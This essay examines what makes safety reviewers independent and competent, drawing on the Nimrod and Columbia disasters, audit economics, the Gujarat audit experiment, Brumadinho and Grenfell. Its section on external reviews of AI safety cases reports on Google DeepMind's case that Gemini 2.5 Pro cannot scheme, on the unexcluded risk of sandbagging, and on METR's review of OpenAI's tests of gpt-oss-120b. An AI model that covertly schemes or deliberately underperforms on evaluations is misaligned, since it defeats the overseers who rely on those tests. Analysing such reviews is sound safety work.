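On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded near Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked or overflowed to where it could touch a very hot air duct. The British government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, traced the danger to the original duct and to two later modifications, one of them to the refuelling system in 1989.

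The Ministry of Defence had already paid for a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that should have found the danger. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, and the ministry's Nimrod project team produced it between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. According to the review, it deliberately did not reveal how much was unfinished when it presented the work as complete. Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

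QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE and was not part of the project team, so it would have had a good claim to be an "independent organisation" under IEC 61508. Yet Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant" in his review. He found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, did not check that BAE had assessed the risks properly, and sent a poorly briefed representative to the decisive meeting. It then indicated that it was satisfied with BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports.

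The arrangement resembled the "modified" review described by the National Academies committee, because the project team was the customer of both BAE and QinetiQ. The team also wanted the safety case finished. The government had formed QinetiQ from its defence research agency in 2001 and partly sold it to private investors in 2003. QinetiQ was a commercial business whose main customer was the ministry, so it had a plausible financial reason to keep the project team happy.

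That does not prove that the money influenced QinetiQ. A reviewer might leave the reports unread because she means to approve the work anyway, but she might also misunderstand her job or be careless. Haddon-Cave's criticisms are mainly about diligence and competence, so Nimrod is strong evidence that organisational separation is not enough, but weaker evidence that a stake in the verdict caused the review to fail.

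Haddon-Cave still made independence one of his four principles for reform. He recommended a new authority to regulate the safety of military aircraft, separate from the teams that managed them. The ministry established the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

### The loss of Columbia

Haddon-Cave devoted part of his review to the parallels between Nimrod and the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the vehicle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its main report that August.

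The shuttle's original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the vehicle, but the board found evidence of foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. Early strikes worried engineers, but as shuttles kept returning safely, managers began to treat the damage as routine maintenance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had called this process the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger accident.

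The safe returns were evidence, but weaker than they seemed. Even if foam had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, which would be a very serious fault, the programme would have had about a 32% chance (0.99^112) of completing the 112 flights before Columbia's last without losing a shuttle to foam.

Earlier approvals also made it awkward to change course. In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the same area of the tank had hit one of the shuttle Atlantis's booster rockets. Managers ordered a study but let the next two flights, including Columbia's, launch before it was due. Anyone who had accepted that decision and now called the foam dangerous would have been admitting that Columbia should not have flown. The GAO's list confines self-review to auditors who have provided other services, but a reviewer who has already approved a hazard faces much the same difficulty, even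 if she moves to another office.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to obtain images of the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule required proof that it was safe. Under that rule, the verdict on the wing would have been "evidence insufficient".

NASA's safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike, but the board found that they were largely passive and accepted the engineering analysis without independently challenging it. Their organisation depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of its own. One official held four roles across the programme, the space centre and headquarters. The board concluded that under these conditions cost and schedule pressures could easily influence safety decisions without anyone intending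 it.

In 1993 a National Academies committee reported that the safety office at the Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the shuttle programme because it answered to the centre's director. But the office was not financially independent, since the programme provided some of the money for its reviews. The board was still objecting to this kind of dependence in 2003.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority with control over technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The last condition changes incentives as well as reporting lines, because someone who does not have to keep a launch date loses less by objecting to a launch. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct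 authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff. NASA later created technical authorities, though nobody can know whether one would have saved Columbia.

### Whether an employee can be independent

Arthur and Nance reject internal review for critical software because a company's quality staff and developers eventually report to the same senior manager, who also wants the product delivered on time. The quality staff therefore have little influence when the schedule is tight. Arthur and Nance quote an earlier author's questions, including whether a meat inspector should work for the packing house and whether an auditor should "work for the company being audited".

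Even a company's outside auditors work for it in the sense that it pays them. A reviewer's stake in the verdict depends on what the company can do to her after she gives an unwelcome answer. The company may need a reason to dismiss an employee, but it can usually let a consultant's contract expire without giving one.

The GAO accepts that auditors inside a government body can be independent, but the head of internal audit must answer to the top of the organisation, sit outside the unit under audit, and be free enough from political pressure to report findings without fear of reprisal. These conditions cover how the auditor is treated after the verdict as well as her position in the organisation. An engineer with similar protection could meet the no-stake part of the definition.

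How close a train maker's engineer comes to having no stake in the verdict depends on how reliably she is protected from being forced out after a rejection. Suppose that losing her job would cost her £300,000, and that she would have no chance of losing it after an approval. If there is a 10% chance that her protection would fail after a rejection, her stake in approving is £30,000, well below the £100,000 stake of the consultant who hopes for another contract. If the chance is 50%, her stake is £150,000. The two reviewers have equal stakes when the chance is one in three.

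An outsider usually cannot tell whether the chance is 10% or 50%, and this is the strongest argument for requiring separation anyway. Anyone can check that the reviewer works for a different company from the developer, but few people can check whether a senior manager would honour a promise to leave her alone. The protection is also most likely to fail when the verdict is most expensive for the company, so its record on minor projects may be a poor guide to how it will hold up on a major one. Aircraft makers such as Boeing face this problem with employees who certify designs on a regulator's behalf.

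Even protections written into law can fail. US inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate, but only an agency's head or deputy may supervise them, and the law bars them from accepting bonuses. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials who had sued. A company could normally withdraw an internal promise to its reviewers much more easily.

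Loyalty is another reason to prefer an outsider. In the valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents favoured their clients even when paid a fixed fee, and an engineer with a secure job may also want her company to succeed. But in the researchers' other experiment, the auditors were outsiders, and those who imagined that the company had hired them were more lenient towards it. An outside reviewer is therefore less likely to favour the developer if someone other than the developer hires her.

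Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply the argument for separation to companies that build the most capable AI systems in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The public cannot check these companies' safety claims for itself, because much of the evidence is confidential and requires expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", and want third parties with deep access to non-public information to do the checking.

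Brundage and colleagues consider third-party status insufficient and would also require auditors to be free from commercial and political influence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable reviewer. People moving from industry to audit roles, or the reverse, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

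## Technical competence as a condition of independence

Cooling-off periods and new payment models can make an auditor less dependent on a company, but they do not help an auditor who cannot follow the company's analysis. Suppose a railway asks a retired judge to review its signalling software. She has no stake in the verdict, and nobody can damage her career. The manufacturer gives her a list of 40 hazards with a test result for each, and she confirms that every hazard has a passing result. She does not know enough about signalling software to notice a hazard the manufacturer has overlooked.

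The main argument for including competence in the definition of independence is that a reviewer who cannot redo the important parts of an analysis has to accept the developer's view of which hazards matter, which tests are relevant and what counts as a pass. She can disagree but has no grounds for doing so, and her approval adds little to the developer's own. NASA's safety staff were in a similar position when they accepted the engineering analysis of the foam strike on Columbia.

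"Technical independence" in IEEE 1012 partly implies competence, because an incompetent reviewer cannot form her own understanding of the problem, however separate she is from the developers.

### The case for keeping the two requirements apart

The opposing view is that competence and independence are separate virtues. Ordinary English already lets us call an engineer with shares in the train maker competent but not independent, and the judge independent but not competent. Using one word for both virtues can hide which was missing. A reviewer who misses a hazard through ignorance needs training or a specialist colleague, whereas one who keeps quiet to protect a contract needs to be paid by someone else. A railway that is told only that its reviewer "lacked independence" may fix the wrong problem. For example, changing how QinetiQ was paid might not have prevented the loss of the Nimrod.

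In its advice to NASA, *ESMD Final Report*, a study by the Complex Systems Research Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists separate requirements that safety decisions be independent of cost and schedule and that "eminently qualified experts" make them. The laboratory then traced each requirement to the part of NASA responsible for meeting it, which would have been harder if the two had been combined.

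A combined test might also let a client accept a reviewer with a stake in the verdict because they are technically competent, or the reverse. This is especially tempting in AI, where experts without shares in the companies may be scarce.

These are good reasons to record the two parts separately and to insist on both. They do not show that the judge's review was independent of the manufacturer in any useful sense, since her conclusion was bound to follow the manufacturer's. The rest of the disagreement is mostly about what the word "independent" means.

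### Five abilities a client can check

A long career in engineering is only indirect evidence that someone can judge a particular system. A client can learn more by checking five narrower abilities. The checks in this table are illustrative:

| Ability | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| Derive the hazards afresh | Ask for her own list of hazards before she sees the developer's |
| Choose the tests | Ask which test results would change her verdict, and why |
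| Notice missing evidence | Give her an old safety case with some of the evidence removed |
| Judge whether a result generalises | Ask how the test conditions differ from real use, and which differences matter |
| Say when the evidence supports no verdict | Include a practice case too weak to justify approval or rejection |

The retired judge would fail at the first of these. The fourth is harder than it looks, because signalling software that ran perfectly for 1,000 hours on a test rig may never have been tested with a broken sensor or a train running backwards. The fifth matters because clients usually want an answer, and a reviewer who is unsure of her own knowledge may find it easier to give one than to explain why she can't.

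A client without its own expertise may be unable to mark a reviewer's answers on a test of competence. Using old cases for the test helps, because a later accident or investigation may have revealed what the original reviewers missed. A good score shows only that a reviewer can do the work, and doesn't guarantee that she will read the reports.

Few people would pass all five checks for a complex system, so a client will usually need a team. Large organisations also struggle to maintain the expertise they need. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, has published a document recording the view that employing experts in every area it covers is "practically impossible", and that technical knowledge is hard to retain where expertise is scarce or staff turnover is high.

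### Why two reviewers can miss the same fault

Hiring a second reviewer seems an obvious protection against the first one's mistakes. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of serious faults. If their errors are unrelated, both miss a given fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their errors are correlated, the formula is

probability that both miss = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

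where p is each reviewer's chance of missing a fault and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 serious faults, the pair lets through 55 instead of 10. A single reviewer who missed only 5% would do better than both of them together.

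*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether people who work separately make unrelated errors. It examined N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. Engineers who calculated the reliability of such systems assumed that the versions would fail independently. This mattered in practice because the Airbus A310 already used a pair of separately written programs to control its wing flaps and slats.

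Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work and required each program to pass 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million.

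Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Writing the programs at different universities did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of those tests too. Chance alone would have produced about 0.3 joint failures, and the correlation between the two programs' failures was nearly 0.6. This pair was extreme, since most pairs of a Virginia program and an Irvine program never failed together.

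About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Experience did not reliably prevent shared faults, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with other programs.

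Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment covered one problem and short programs, written mostly by people with less than a year of experience outside their degrees. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method could be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless or that the result would hold for other software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

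Reviewing a safety case is different from writing a program, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate how correlated two reviewers' errors will be, but it suggests that assuming no correlation is optimistic. The correlation is probably highest when both reviewers start from the developer's list of hazards, because both can then easily overlook a hazard that isn't on it. A client can reduce the correlation by choosing reviewers with different training and asking each for written conclusions before they talk to each other.

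AI could increase the correlation again. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. If a developer and its reviewer use the same model to search for hazards, they may miss the same ones.

### Lack of skill and lack of access

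A reviewer with all five abilities can still produce a weak review if she lacks access, time or tools. An expert in braking software who never sees the test data is little better able to review it than the retired judge, but her problem can be fixed faster. The developer can give her the data in an afternoon, far less time than the judge would need to learn software engineering.

The difference also affects whether the blame falls on the client for appointing an unskilled reviewer or on the developer for withholding evidence that a skilled reviewer needed. Outsiders can often tell the two cases apart by asking the reviewer what she was not given and how it might have changed her verdict. A skilled reviewer should be able to answer in detail. Two recent reviews of AI companies' work contain such answers.

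### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Test results indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

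*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who spent about one day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in all. Together they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, though for some it was their first safety case. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

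The reviewers derived the hazards for themselves. Some routes to harm were direct, such as a cyberattack by the model or an accident after staff used it outside safe limits. In others, the present model or the staff's reliance on it first weakened the company's defences, and a later model exploited that weakness. Barrett and colleagues concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without scheming.

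They then looked for exceptions to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. Two incidents involved no stealth at all. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million.

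These examples are weaker than they appear because both were accidents, whereas the safety case was about a model that schemes and has to avoid being caught. The Knight Capital loss is also below Barrett and colleagues' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure still counts against Google DeepMind's supporting premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

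The most useful part of the review may be its treatment of the test results. Two of the reviewers asked whether the tasks measured the right ability, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had clearly done badly on them, and whether it would do as badly in real use. They found moderate support for the claim that the model could not reliably do the tested tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in deployment. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test.

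Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a high-stakes deployment decision and found "important gaps and shortcomings", which amounts to a verdict that the evidence was insufficient. They attributed the gaps more to the state of the field than to Google DeepMind. They had set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's optimism. Experiments on assigned roles suggest that this approach could have introduced its own bias.

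Lack of access explains much of what the reviewers could not check. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy the model or had written it as research. They did not know which teams would use the model, whether "internal deployment" extended to Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or which tools the model would have. If the company had a detailed hazard analysis, the reviewers had not seen it. Some of the gaps they found may therefore be in what the company published rather than in its safety work.

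### METR's review of OpenAI's tests

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, saw more of a company's private material in 2025 but had a much narrower task. It reviewed the method of experiments that OpenAI ran while preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone would be able to download and train further. OpenAI gave the model extra training of the kind a malicious user might attempt, to see whether it would reach the "High" level of risk in the company's own safety framework, either in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

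OpenAI supplied an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of another model that had been through the same treatment. It required recommendations to concern catastrophic risk and to propose either additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

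METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the experts' scores on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a small error in that test could have decided whether a model counted as High. By asking for further checks on it, METR identified the test on which the verdict was most likely to depend. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one.

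OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. The figures in METR's own table add up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 |

The difference may come from one urgent recommendation that METR classed as only partially addressed. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented the other five urgent ones. Counting adopted recommendations is a crude measure in any case, because the one that OpenAI did not fully adopt was probably among the most important.

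In that recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it used a "holistic process" covering test results, threat models, safeguards and other matters. When METR raised the point again, the company said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had measured the model's abilities, but it could not know how high a score would have counted as dangerous, however much its reviewers knew about biology.

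METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it, so it gave no verdict on the model's safety. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, though it says its conclusions did not change. METR could examine private documents, of which Barrett and colleagues had few, but unlike them it could not choose its own questions and had to keep to OpenAI's.

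### How a separate reviewer can lose expertise and standing

A competent reviewing body may lose its competence. After the Columbia board called for a separate technical authority, NASA planned an Independent Technical Authority. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, built a computer simulation to see how the plan might go wrong. They ran it 200 times, varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction.

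In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, but its effectiveness slowly declined because years of success made safety look like a solved problem and the quality of the safety analyses fell. In the other runs, the authority soon lost its credibility and accidents became frequent. NASA then spent more on safety, but this didn't help much because the authority's engineers had lost too much standing.

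Dulac and colleagues thought recruitment could give an early warning of this decline, and they considered the authority's ability to keep attracting the best people one of the most promising signs of its health. Good engineers want jobs that their colleagues respect. If the authority loses influence, fewer of them will apply, and a weaker staff will then reduce its influence further.

The authority's senior engineers had separate budgets and managers, but they relied on safety analyses by NASA and contractor staff outside the authority. Some of the people assisting them also worked on the projects under review. Dulac and colleagues concluded that this reliance "reduces the effective independence" of the authority, a conclusion close to the argument for including competence in the definition.

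NASA had already given up some of its expertise. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, by Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, describes a strong safety programme that NASA set up after the Apollo fire. The programme kept its name, but most of its important functions disappeared or passed to contractors. In an earlier simulation by Dulac and colleagues, giving contractors more work had little effect on risk until NASA could no longer oversee them properly. Risk then rose steeply.

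These simulations show what follows from the researchers' assumptions, which came from accident reports, NASA's plans and their own experience of the agency. They are not observations of a real authority, so the three-quarters figure is not a forecast. Dulac and colleagues also did not test whether engineers lose their skill when they stop designing things. That loss seems likely in a field that changes quickly, because a reviewer who last built a system ten years ago may not know how current ones fail.

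One possible remedy is to put respected engineers in safety posts. In a later simulation, for which the MIT laboratory interviewed 44 NASA employees, this made the finished spacecraft much safer and added little expense or delay. Another possible remedy is to rotate engineers between design and review, which would keep their knowledge current. But an engineer who expects to return to a project next year has something to lose by rejecting it.

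## Financial stakes

A reviewer can have a stake in the verdict that isn't in her contract, such as when she expects to work on the project again next year. Money can influence her through her fee, contract renewal, dependence on one client, the sale of other services, or shares in the developer. Auditors and assessors have rules about all of these, but some rules are much easier to enforce than others.

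### Contingent fees

A contingent fee depends on what the reviewer finds. If a developer pays £50,000 for an approval and nothing for a rejection, the reviewer has a £50,000 stake in approving. Other contracts can have the same effect less openly. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, used to earn most of their fee only if the borrower chose to use their rating, so an agency that gave a harsh rating could go mostly unpaid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies in 2008 that required payment up front.

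Contingent fees are fairly easy to ban because the condition is usually in the contract, where a regulator can read it. The ISA Working Group rules them out for safety assessors, US securities rules forbid them for company auditors, and Illinois bans contingent payment for auditors of frontier AI.

### Renewal of the contract

Suppose a reviewer makes a profit of £200,000 a year from a developer, under a contract that pays the same fee whatever she concludes. She expects the contract to run for five more years with probability 0.8 if she approves the developer's new system, and with probability 0.3 if she rejects it. Otherwise it ends. Her stake is

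(0.8 − 0.3) × 5 × £200,000 = £500,000

A ban on contingent fees would stop the developer from promising the reviewer £500,000 for an approval, but she would still have £500,000 at stake in the renewal of her contract. The ban doesn't cover that money because her fee for the current review is the same whatever she concludes. The prospect of renewal can influence her even if nobody at the developer threatens her or mentions it.

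The true stake may be smaller. Money that arrives over five years is worth less than money today, and at an interest rate of 10% the stake falls to about £379,000. If she could use the time to earn £150,000 a year from other clients, losing this one would cost her only £50,000 a year, and her stake would be £125,000. A reviewer whose skills are in demand therefore has less to lose by rejecting a system.

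Rotation rules reduce the stake by limiting how long a reviewer may serve one client. With a three-year limit and the same gap between the probabilities, the reviewer's stake would be £200,000 in the first year, £100,000 in the second and nothing in the third. Listed companies in the UK must eventually change their audit firm. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of mandatory rotation, but it was never adopted. But rotation removes reviewers just as they come to know a system well, and it does not stop them from seeking a reputation for leniency to attract the next client.

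### Dependence on one client

A reviewing firm with 20 clients, each worth £200,000 a year, has more to lose from a bad approval than a firm with one. If people discover that it approved a dangerous system to please a client, it may lose the other 19, worth £3.8 million a year. A firm with a single client has no other business to lose, so in the threshold model its loss from approving an unsafe system, A, is smaller, while its stake, b, is just as large.

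The accountants' international code of ethics treats heavy dependence on one client's fees as a threat to an auditor's independence. If an audit firm draws more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for two years running, it must tell those who oversee the company and arrange a review of its work by another accountant. Under the current version, it must normally give up the audit after five such years.

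That limit would be hard to apply to AI. A firm needs at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15% of its income, and only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so a specialist would have to find much of its income elsewhere. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many AI assessors are small organisations and could easily come to rely on regular contracts from one company.

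Having many clients doesn't remove a reviewer's financial stake in the verdict. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if the prospect of repeat business influenced ratings.

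### Sale of other services

A reviewer may earn more from advising a developer than from reviewing it. The developer can then punish an unwelcome verdict by cancelling the advisory work, which attracts less attention than dismissing the reviewer.

Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron is the usual example. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The fees make this plausible, but they don't show how much the other services contributed to the failure, because Andersen would have had a $25 million audit to protect even if it had sold Enron nothing else.

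After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and several other services to the public companies they audit. A similar rule for safety reviewers would also keep them from reviewing some of their own work.

### Shares in the developer

Suppose a reviewer owns £300,000 of shares in an AI company and expects a rejection to lower the price by 10%. She then expects to lose £30,000 if she rejects. Shares in a competitor could give her a stake in rejecting. An accident would also lower the company's share price, so her shares give her some reason to be accurate, though a much weaker one if she can sell them before an accident.

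Accountancy rules forbid an audit firm, its audit team and their immediate families from owning shares in the company being audited. A similar ban is harder to apply in AI because some of the best-qualified assessors used to work at AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie explain that former employees often cannot sell their shares until some time after they leave. A strict ban would exclude them until they could sell. A client may be tempted to make an exception for the expert who understands the system best.

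### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm to audit it. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but for many years these rules did not produce honest reports.

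Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the reports unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 they randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system that ran for two years.

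| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None until late in the second year, and then only for research | 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year only |

In a back-check, staff from engineering colleges repeated the auditor's pollutant measurements at the same place. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

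Late in the second year the colleges also checked some ordinary plants. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit for fine dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found 59% above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors were apparently inventing figures low enough to pass but high enough not to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance.

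The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the reformed plants than at the ordinary ones, so the reform is unlikely to have worked simply by attracting more honest firms. The reform did not end false reporting, however, since 39% of the dust readings at the reformed plants still lay just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

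The reformed plants also polluted less than the ordinary plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the 0.21 estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

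The experiment cannot show which part of the reform worked, because the sample was too small to test the parts separately and every reformed plant received all of them. Random assignment and central payment removed most of the auditor's stake in a favourable report. Back-checks gave her more to lose from a false report, and the higher fee made her job more worth keeping. The result is strong evidence for removing the stake and rewarding accuracy together, but it does not show whether removing the stake alone would have been enough.

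The accuracy pay started a year later than the other reforms, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. That suggests the pay had an additional effect, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, and something else may have changed at the start of that year.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors were not randomly assigned. The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

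A safety reviewer's work is harder to check than an emissions reading from a chimney. A second team could repeat some of the tests the reviewer relied on, but no one can measure whether a new signalling system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a crash.

### The Brumadinho dam

In January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho, killing 272 people, counting two unborn babies. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified it as stable, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) by ECCHR, a human-rights organisation in Berlin. The subsidiary was organisationally separate from Vale but depended on it financially for the contract.

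It is established that the subsidiary signed the certificate and that the dam collapsed, but the subsidiary's reasons for signing are only alleged. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* reports critics' allegation that TÜV SÜD's employees noticed that the dam fell short of the required stability factors and adopted new, faulty calculation methods instead of refusing to sign. One of the subsidiary's engineers reportedly told Brazilian police in 2019 that he had felt pressured to sign or risk losing the contract.

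If the courts accept this account, Brumadinho will be a clear example of a reviewer's stake in contract renewal overriding its technical judgement. But engineers can honestly disagree about how to calculate a dam's stability, and using a wrong method does not by itself show a motive. TÜV SÜD has expressed condolences but accepted no responsibility, and has defended the declaration in court as lawful.

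The criminal courts have not yet reached a verdict. Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais charged two companies and 16 people in 2020, but a dispute over jurisdiction held up the case until December 2022. Hearings began in February 2026 and are scheduled to run until May 2027, according to ECCHR (2026). Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish a separate investigation in late 2026 or early 2027.

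About 1,400 claimants are also suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for roughly €600 million, according to their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, in *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026). After three days of hearings that May, the firm reported in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) that the court was examining the company's liability in more detail and would hear technical experts and witnesses.

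### Building control in England

English law lets most people who commission building work choose who decides whether it meets the building regulations. Since the Building Act 1984, private inspectors have been able to compete with local councils for this role.

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. In its final report (September 2024), the public inquiry found that private inspectors had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, which conflicted with their role as "guardians of the public interest". Councils competed for the same clients and so had a similar conflict. At Grenfell, the council owned the tower and its own building control department checked the refurbishment, so a private inspector's fee cannot explain the failure there.

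The inquiry asked for an independent panel to consider whether organisations with a commercial interest should do building control work, and the government appointed one under the engineer Dame Judith Hackitt. Its report, Building Control Independent Panel (2026), concluded that letting clients choose their regulator is incompatible with impartial decisions. Competition can push fees below the cost of a proper inspection, and the panel heard concerns that client pressure was determining how often inspectors visited.

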